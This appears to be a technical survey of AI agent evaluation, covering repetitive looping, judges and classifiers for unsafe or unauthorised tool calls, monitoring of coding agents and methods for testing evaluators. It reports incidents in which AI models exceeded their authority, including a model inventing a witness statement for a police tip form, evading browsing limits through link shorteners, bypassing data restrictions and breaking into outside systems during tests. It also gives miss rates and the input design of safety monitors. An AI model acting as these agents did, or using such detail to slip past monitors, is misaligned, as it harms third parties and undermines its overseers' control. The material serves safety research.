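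Similar calls are a weak sign that an agent is stuck, because changing one word of a search can bring up the right page. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls, which use the same tool with different arguments and either return the same observation or differ only by a small edit. When the agent had its full history, these calls were more common in runs that solved the task than in runs that failed. A judge can take the goal into account, and GPT-4o detected looping well on AgentRewardBench, but running a judge at every step is expensive. Lee and Choi avoid most of that cost by using a cheap rule to decide when to run the judge.

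### Why agents repeat themselves

Long runs can produce more text than a model can read at once, so agent software often replaces older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this affected looping in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, over 300 CodeGym tasks. The agent looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, in 57.3% when the software summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

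One cause of loops is that the agent loses the record of what it has done. Chen and colleagues took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before the agent's next action, and made a copy of each that left out the most recent completed call and its result. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The two versions differed only in that record, so this is good evidence that losing it causes immediate repeats.

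Recording a call's result does more to keep an agent from repeating the call than recording its intention to make it. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues replaced the record of the call with a note that the agent had proposed it but not run it. The agent then made the call in 73.9% of samples, about as often as before its first run. The rate was 29.0% when the note also gave the result, and 16.5% with the actual record. A summary that lists plans without results will therefore do little to prevent repeats.

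Keeping a record of past calls doesn't eliminate loops either. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the agent's context. Loop rates were still 52.0% to 62.7% when summaries included a list or trace of past calls.

Stronger models also loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of the tasks without history compression and 34.3% with it. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression, its loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Chen and colleagues compressed Gemini's history once it reached only 1,400 tokens, far less than the model can read, so an operator who compresses later may see fewer loops.

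### Whether loops cause failure

Runs that loop fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models with compressed histories, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs. The failure rates were 85% with loops and 68% without for Qwen3-8B, and 48% with loops and 12% without for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Loops use up steps, so they could cause some of these failures, but a hard task could also cause both the loop and the failure. Hard tasks tend to take longer, and a longer run has more opportunities to repeat a call. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions on average than its loop-free ones. Looping actions also rose from 4.1% of its first five steps to 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

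With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for tasks with a loop as for tasks without one. For tasks with a repeated call that returned a new observation, they were 2.00 times as high. This suggests that wasted calls are not the main reason looping runs fail, because repeats that returned new information had a stronger link with failure than loops did. Both kinds of repeat are probably, at least in part, signs of a long or difficult task.

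### Interrupting a loop

Chen and colleagues tried several responses on Qwen3-8B with compressed histories. The table also includes the result of training the model on its own loops.

| Response | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Make the agent reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
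| Remind the agent when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Train on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The loop rate is an unfair measure of the three responses that wait until the agent is stuck, because a run counts as looping from its first repeat. But they barely improved anything else. Ending the run saved about two steps per task and may have cut off some agents that would have recovered. (Each of the four interventions had only one run per task, so differences of a few points in success could be chance.)

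The duplicate blocker refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate of 46.7% includes refused attempts, and only 5.7% of runs executed a looping action. The agent still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and used slightly more tokens. A blocker can compare only the calls, because it acts before the new observation exists. In the six-step refund example, it would return "pending" for the second status check even though the payment had cleared.

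Reminders worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing analyses, where they stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The agent had finished its work but kept repeating a call, and the reminder forced it to write a summary. On CodeGym, a looping agent usually still has to work out which action is missing, and a reminder doesn't supply that.

Lee and Choi found a similar limit with desktop agents. After written feedback about a loop, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. They instead sample four possible next actions, discard those that match the loop, and let the model choose from the rest. This works only if the samples differ. All four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in 8.4%.

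On OSWorld, this method raised a smaller model's success rate from 32.8% to 34.8%. With the larger model, some loops became false successes because the agent escaped them and then declared the task done too early. Lee and Choi therefore added a second rule, which lets the agent finish only if all the sampled actions indicate that the task is complete. The two rules together raised the larger model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%, while written feedback about loops raised it to 37.0%.

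Other systems turn to the user or a stronger model. OpenDev first warns the agent and, if the call recurs, pauses to ask the user, since the model can't ignore a pause the way it can a warning. OpenRouter offers to run one turn on a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one.

### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop, the training method Chen and colleagues propose, takes both its good and bad examples from the agent's own runs. It pairs each looping action with the first later action in the run that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the server-counting case, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server as visited is the good one. Nobody has to label the examples, and the run doesn't have to succeed. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

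The training itself uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method that minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the history before the looping action y⁻, and y⁺ is the later action that broke the loop. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training weighs the difference. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻ than it was in the original model.

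The comparison between the two actions is essential. A model trained only to imitate the good actions still looped in 37.7% of runs. Training on pairs of random later actions from the same runs was not enough either. On a separate set of tasks, brief training on these random pairs lowered the loop rate from 66.1% to 54.8%, but as much training as DeLoop received left it at 69.5%.

A low loop rate alone doesn't show that an agent has improved, because an agent that hardly acts will hardly ever loop. Chen and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose each action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, because the agent can't tell whether it has already taken that action. An agent with at most ε looping actions per task can then take at most ε/δ actions after compression on average. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is half an action per task. One training setting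 came close to this extreme of inaction, with a loop rate of 0.7%, only 1.6 steps per task and a success rate of 19.3%.

The main DeLoop model also learned to stop sooner. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, it ended the task in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. It chose the recorded loop-breaking action about as often as before, in roughly a fifth of cases. But most of the steps it saved seem to have been wasted. On the 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps, while the original model solved the same share in 13.0. It also looped less at every stage of a run, so shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement.

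The training also made the model less likely to retry a call that had returned different results earlier, even when retrying was reasonable. It did so in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7% before training. An agent that has to wait for payments to clear might therefore give up too soon.

Larger models gained more from the training. Task success rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. If loops caused failure, and runs that stopped looping failed only as often as other loop-free runs, success should have risen by about 9 points for the 8B model and 7 points for the 14B model. It actually rose by 0.8 and 7.2 points. Only the 14B result fits a causal link, and neither result is a clean test because the training also changed when the agents stopped.

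### Finding missing limits before an agent runs

Some endless runs are possible only because the code around the agent has no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built IAL-Scan to find such code without running it. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) It works in five stages:

1. It reads a project's Python code and translates the conventions of eight agent frameworks into common terms, such as model calls, tool calls, loops, changes of state and limits.
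2. It connects these in a graph, including links that exist only through the framework, as when a developer registers a tool in one file and the framework calls it from another.
3. It looks for cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat costly calls or keep adding to the agent's state.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on the turns of an inner agent, for example, doesn't limit an outer loop that restarts that agent whenever a reviewer rejects its answer.
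5. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining cases and removes likely false alarms.

In one project, the code calls the model again each time its reply contains a web search request, and adds each exchange to the message history. The loop ends only when a reply contains no such request. If the model kept requesting searches, the loop would continue at growing cost.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects with IAL-Scan, which reported 74 problems. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In all six false alarms, the code had a working limit that the tool failed to recognise. The reviewers confirmed a problem when they found no effective limit in the code, so the results don't show how often these agents run endlessly in practice.

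IAL-Scan's recall is uncertain. Two other methods, a coding agent and a model reading files one by one, found seven real cases that it had missed. IAL-Scan found 68 of the 75 known cases, or 91%, but all three methods may have missed others. Its results also vary between runs because of the GPT-5.5 stage, which kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed problems in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

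Hou and colleagues exclude runs that stall for reasons not visible in the code, so an agent with a 30-step limit could pass IAL-Scan and still waste all 30 steps. A limit also doesn't make the repeated action harmless. Suppose the refund agent's code retries the payment until the provider confirms it. IAL-Scan should flag the missing limit, and a cap of three attempts would fix that flaw. But if the provider accepts each payment and is slow to confirm, three attempts would send the customer $306.

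## Detecting unsafe and unauthorised actions

A refund agent that pays the same customer $102 three times is stuck in a loop, and it has also paid out $204 that the shop never authorised. Whether an action was authorised and whether it was harmful are separate tests, and an executed action is unsafe if it was either unauthorised or harmful.

### Authority and harm

In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026), judges decide whether the agent in each run stayed within the scope the user permitted, and whether it did or enabled something unsafe, even at the user's request. Four versions of the refund run show the four possible combinations of verdicts.

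| | Harmless in itself | Harmful in itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | After all the checks, the agent refunds $102 to the customer's card | Following the shop's instructions, the agent confirms the card by emailing its full number |
| **Not authorised** | The agent refunds $102 to an eligible customer before the check that gives it authority to pay | The agent sends the $102 to another customer's card |

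Only the first version is safe. A test for policy compliance would pass the agent that emails the card number, because the policy itself is flawed. An evaluator that looked only for damage would pass the agent that paid before the check.

The definition covers only executed actions. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital. Nobody asks it for anything improper, but it proposes uploading the records to an outside service to save time. A developer would want to know about that proposal, but it counts as an unsafe action only if the agent carries out the upload.

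Researchers differ on whether to count unauthorised calls that never take effect. Under Wang and Gao's instructions, an agent that reads a malicious web page and ignores it is safe, but an unauthorised call can count against the agent even if a server rejects it. Other studies leave out calls that never took effect, so their rates aren't comparable with Wang and Gao's.

### The same command in different contexts

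The text of a tool call is often not enough to tell whether an action is unsafe or unauthorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, points out that uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to the team's private repository or a public one. Similarly, whether the command `git reset --hard` discards work depends on whether there are uncommitted changes.

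Whether an action is authorised depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user did not necessarily mean that job, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

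Ordinary actions can also cause harm in combination. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that puts a phone in a microwave and turns the microwave on. Putting an object in a microwave and turning it on are both normal kitchen actions.

### From a tool call to a decision

Most safety checks combine cheap rules with a judge, roughly in this order:

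1. **Classify the call by its effect and reversibility.** Looking up an order changes nothing, an edited draft is easy to restore, and a payment may be impossible to recover.
2. **Apply fixed rules.** Code allows calls that are known to be harmless and blocks those that are never acceptable.
3. **Send unclear cases to a judge.** The judge receives the proposed call, the user's request and whatever context it needs.
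4. **Allow, block or ask.** A person decides when the judge can't establish what the user wanted.

In the refund example, one rule allows the agent to look up the verified customer's order, and another blocks a refund of $120 because it exceeds the order total minus the fee. If the customer wants the $102 on a different card, no simple rule determines whether to allow it. The judge might find that the customer has already proved ownership of the new card, or it might pass the question to an employee.

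*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the rules into a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files it would touch. Deleting a database scores 0.95. The system approves calls below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a judge, which labels them "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". For uncertain calls, the system uses a further prompt to assess whether the call more likely came from the user's intent or from instructions planted by an attacker. The full system, which also filters inputs and can undo changes, reduced unsafe behavior by about 38% on average compared with an unprotected agent.

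A design like this depends on the scores the rules assign. If sending an email always scored below the lower threshold, the message with the full card number would never reach the judge.

### Checking before execution or reviewing afterwards

A check before execution can prevent the harm, but it must be fast and can't use the result of the call. A review afterwards can use the whole run and a slower judge, but by then the payment has gone to the wrong card. The review can still limit the damage if someone reads the alert in time to reverse the payment, and it can find cases that the first check missed.

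Anthropic monitors its own model tests both while they run and afterwards. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors search finished transcripts for escapes and for faults in the test environment.

### How well judges recognise unsafe runs

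Wang and Gao tested judges on 5,219 finished runs from four collections. R-Judge and ATBench500 cover a range of risky behavior, TraceSafe consists of tool-using runs that its makers altered, and MCPHunt tests whether agents carry data such as passwords from one service to another. Each judge scored a run from 1 (clearly authorised and safe) to 5 (severe or actual harm), and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

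JEV is a decision model. The other four judges were ordinary language models, and GLM-5.2 did best of those four. The rates below come from the published counts.

| Collection | Unsafe runs | JEV recall | JEV false alarms | GLM recall | GLM false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 298 of 564 | 85% | 8% | 88% | 1% |
| ATBench500 | 250 of 500 | 99% | 12% | 77% | 2% |
| TraceSafe | 270 of 540 | 64% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
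| MCPHunt | 797 of 3,615 | 69% | 17% | 31% | 2% |

JEV had a higher average F1 than GLM (77.8 to 74.1), but it isn't necessarily better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. It flagged about 15% of safe runs on average, and GLM about 2%. The models may differ in how readily they give a score of 3, and GLM might catch more unsafe runs if a score of 2 were enough to flag one. Comparing their recall at the same false-alarm rate would show which model distinguishes the runs better.

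JEV took a median of one second per run and cost about $0.0002, while GLM took 33 seconds and cost about $0.015. Wang and Gao suggest using JEV to screen large numbers of finished runs and a slower judge to review the runs it flags. The slower judge can remove false alarms, but it can't catch the 31% of unsafe MCPHunt runs that JEV missed.

The rates in the table leave out runs for which the judge returned no valid verdict, and those were not a random sample. On ATBench500, GLM gave a verdict on 95% of the safe runs but only 72% of the unsafe ones. Counting the missing verdicts as misses lowers GLM's recall from 77% to 56%, and JEV's from 99% to 96%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an accuracy of 98.7% on the same collection, but it gave a verdict on only 6% of the unsafe runs. Perhaps some models, or the companies that host them, refuse to process harmful material. Whatever the cause, an operator should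 send a run without a verdict to a person instead of treating it as safe.

Wang and Gao revised the labels for TraceSafe and MCPHunt, which make up four-fifths of the runs, so that an agent that resisted an attack would count as safe. The change is sensible, but they also wrote the scoring rules, and labels from outsiders might match those rules less well.

Their comparison doesn't include AgentAuditor (2025), which they describe as giving a judge relevant reasoning from earlier cases. For the refund shop, that could mean showing the judge how employees ruled on previous requests to change cards.

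### Counting only executed violations

Zhang and colleagues studied whether instructions with no malicious content can make an agent less safe. The instructions were "skills", which are reusable written procedures for tasks such as editing a picture and publishing it. Five models attempted matched pairs of benign and harmful requests from three benchmarks, with and without the skills.

The main measure was the unsafe action rate, the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent carried out at least one violation. Code decided cases verifiable from a call's arguments, its result or a change of state. A judge decided those that required interpreting the request or the affected content. It received the request, the visible history and a description of the task's risks. To avoid biasing its verdict, the researchers didn't show it the skills or tell it whether the agent had used them.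 They excluded runs that the evidence left unresolved.

On average, skills raised both accuracy on benign requests and the unsafe action rate by 10.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also compared runs of the same harmful requests with and without skills. The totals match those for one model, Qwen3-30B. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so a test that checked only for completion would have counted them as harmless failures.

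They then added a guard, a language model that checked each proposed call before execution and could end the run. The results below are for Qwen3-30B with skills.

| Benchmark | Unsafe action rate | Harmful goal achieved | Accuracy on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% → 44.0% | 52.7% → 28.7% | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% → 6.9% | 13.9% → 2.0% | 79.0% → 71.9% |
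| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% → 20.0% | 55.4% → 3.1% | 60.0% → 52.3% |

On LPS-Bench the guard almost eliminated completed harm, but one run in five still included a violation, apparently because the agents had done something unsafe before the guard stopped them. The reductions may be somewhat overstated, because language models served as both the guard and part of the evaluation. If both miss the same kind of violation, the guard lets it through and the evaluation doesn't count it.

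All of these rates come from requests chosen to be harmful, so they don't predict how often an agent would misbehave for ordinary users.

### The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

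- **Tools that can't change anything**, such as reading and searching files, run without a check.
- **Edits inside the project folder** also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
- **Everything else**, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model with more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletions, disabling logging and using credentials the agent happened to find. Its first stage outputs only "yes" or "no" and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage evaluates the same evidence with written reasoning.

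Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier that an action is safe, and leaving out the tool results keeps instructions planted in them away from the classifier. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions when it received both the prose and the tool results. But without the tool results, it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one the agent made up.

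Anthropic measured errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses out of 52 cases, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also miss more often.

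In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one case, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried different instructions to fix this but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

### Comparing the classifier with people

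Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous actions a person would catch. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a prepared environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed.

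The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a real database would probably be more careful. But the testers' attention also declined during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Real users plausibly tire in the same way, since they now approve 97% of requests.

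Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with a much less favourable result. The test's 128 scenarios varied features such as how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (about 20%).

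Some of those misses were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. But the miss rate was still 70% among the 160 actions it did check. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, as the agent. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and people verified the labels. The test also concentrated on difficult cases, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. Together with the 89% success rate on clearly dangerous commands, these results suggest that the classifier is good at recognising obvious danger and much worse at judging the limits of a vague request.

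Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from exceeding its authority. An employee had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The role would have given the employee the access they asked for, so a check based only on whether the action served the goal would have allowed it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

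OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents after they act. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company's monitor examined tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. People on the safety and security teams reviewed these conversations, many of which came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming.

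If each conversation is one run, fewer than one in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert. A team can review that many by hand, but the low number could mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed some misbehaviour. OpenAI's best evidence that the monitor didn't miss much is that it flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not. However, employees report only what they notice, and those cases may also be easier than most for the monitor to detect.

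OpenAI hopes to make the monitor faster, which could eventually allow it to check actions before they happen.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models that their developers did not intend. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact".

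In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

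Whether the model had authority to submit the form is debatable, but inventing a witness statement for the police is harmful no matter who permits it. A script that compared the run with the list of banned actions would probably have passed the run, since "destructive" is the only item that might apply. A judge that also checked for harm would have been much more likely to catch the problem.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which limited the damage but also meant that nobody there raised an alarm. Anthropic has turned off live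 internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its search for relevant transcripts had missed the set that contained it.

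Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 2%) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The original oversight had nothing to do with a judge's accuracy. Even an accurate judge will miss a break-in if it isn't given the transcript.

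Incident reports show how often an agent misbehaves only if they give the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives this number for a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

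### Missed harms and needless interruptions

Blocking more actions prevents more harm but also stops more legitimate work. If p is the probability that an action is unsafe, H the cost of letting an unsafe one through, and c the cost of blocking a safe one, then blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (c + H). Suppose a refund to the wrong card loses $102, and a needless block costs the shop $3 of an employee's time. The shop should then stop any such refund with more than a 2.9% chance of being unsafe. For an action that could wipe out the customer database, the threshold would be close to zero, and for an edit that someone can undo in a second it would be high. A single threshold for every action would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, so the classification by effect and reversibility matters even when a judge makes the final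 decision.

The same reasoning applies to the second stage of auto mode. If 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, Anthropic's error rates for harmless and unauthorised actions imply that the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier would block about 40 and miss three or four. The second stage therefore avoids roughly 390 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the typical harm is a lost hour of work, but not if it is a deleted production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

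Sending every doubtful case to a person can cause reviewers to miss harmful actions, because people who answer many harmless requests become worse at spotting the dangerous one, as Anthropic's testers did.

Another option is to make each block less disruptive. The guard that Zhang and colleagues tested ended the run whenever it blocked a call, which partly explains why accuracy on benign tasks fell by up to 7.7 points. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it try a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt. But this also gives an agent that keeps trying to finish its task more chances to get around the restriction, and Fortune reports that most of the behavior Anthropic disclosed in October was of this kind. Auto mode therefore hands the decision back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

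## Testing whether an evaluator can be trusted

A judge that flags 75% of a shop's faulty refund runs may be detecting the faults, or it may flag most refund runs regardless of what the agent did. To find out, a tester needs runs whose correct verdict is already known. People can label real agent runs, or the tester can insert known faults into sound runs.

### Human labels

Labelled runs contain an agent's actual faults in their real proportions, but labelling them is slow. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits agents in industrial workflows, reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. At that pace, 1,000 runs would take one person 130 to 200 hours. If 2% of the runs were faulty, only 20 would be available for measuring recall.

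People also disagree, and how much depends on the question. Reviewers in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) mostly agreed on whether an agent had fully completed a computer task, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. When two annotators in *AlphaDiana* (2026) labelled which kinds of error a run contained, their kappa was only 0.47. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.54. The model may be as good as a person at this task, or the labels may be too noisy to show a difference.

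Labeling only flagged runs, as Pisupati and colleagues and Procedure-Aware Evaluation do, measures a judge's precision but not its recall. Preference labels, which record which of two outputs people like better, are even less informative because they don't identify the faults a judge missed.

### Injected faults and paired discrimination

Software engineers have long tested their tests by making a small deliberate mistake in a working program and checking whether a test fails. The same method works for judges. The tester copies a sound agent run, changes one thing in the copy, and has the judge assess the two versions separately.

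Suppose a judge assesses 100 such pairs. It flags only the faulty version in 60 pairs, only the sound version in 5, both in 20 and neither in 15. Its recall is 80%, but 20 of those 80 flags are on runs that it would have flagged anyway. Paired discrimination corrects for this:

paired discrimination = (60 − 5) / 100 = 0.55

The judge's paired discrimination is its flag rate on the faulty versions (80%) minus its flag rate on the sound ones (25%), or 55 percentage points. If the judge's input doesn't include the fault, it receives the same input for both versions, so its expected paired discrimination is zero no matter how many runs it flags.

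Injecting faults into agent runs gives exact labels with little effort, but it tests the evaluator only on faults that someone thought of and does not measure how often they occur. Each altered run usually contains one isolated mistake, whereas a real agent may make several, with one leading to the next.

### The *trajectory-judge* study

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* uses a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the customer or passes the case to a person, and replies. Like a real payment service, the payment tool doesn't require an eligibility check, so a refund can go through even if the agent skips that step. A program injects a fault by editing one step and rerunning the edited calls, so every observation comes from the environment. The test set has 100 sound runs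 and 50 runs with each of six faults, 400 in total.

Five judges assessed the runs. The first was a script with eight rules. The second, the reply judge, was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and it saw only the request and the final reply. The third, the 14B step judge, was the same model, but it saw the whole trajectory and was instructed to check each step. The fourth was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which received the same step-checking prompt. The fifth was a majority vote over three samples from the 14B step judge. The table shows the share of runs that the first four flagged.

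| Injected fault | Reply changes | Rules | Reply judge, 14B | Step judge, 14B | Step judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price despite a fee | No | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
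| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| None (sound runs) | | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| **Paired discrimination, all faults** | | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.83 | −0.01 |

The reply judge had no way to detect the first four faults, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76%, with paired discrimination of zero on all four. It flagged some kinds of case much more often than others, including 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds but none of the 50 sound runs in which the agent passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a person. Faults that fit only into refund cases therefore seemed the easiest for it to catch.

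The 14B step judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 sound runs. It did much worse on the reply, catching only 9 of 50 invented promises. The promises came from a set of four sentences. The judge caught the offer of a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription that no observation mentioned. The judge marked all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A prompt about steps evidently doesn't ensure that a judge compares the reply with the evidence, so an operator should test that ability separately.

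The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, but its F1 was still 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. Flagging every run would have scored 0.86. The judge's explanations were somewhat informative, naming the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the 14B step judge's compute without improving it (paired discrimination was 0.81). Voting helps only when a judge's mistakes vary from one sample to the next, and here they mostly did not. The vote missed invented promises in 42 runs, and all three samples had passed 32 of those runs.

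### Separating the view from the instruction

The reply judge and the 14B step judge saw different inputs and had different tasks. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of input and task with the 14B model, adding 41 sound runs so that every faulty run could be compared with its original.

| View | Instruction | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Sound runs flagged |
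|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Whole trajectory | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Whole trajectory | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

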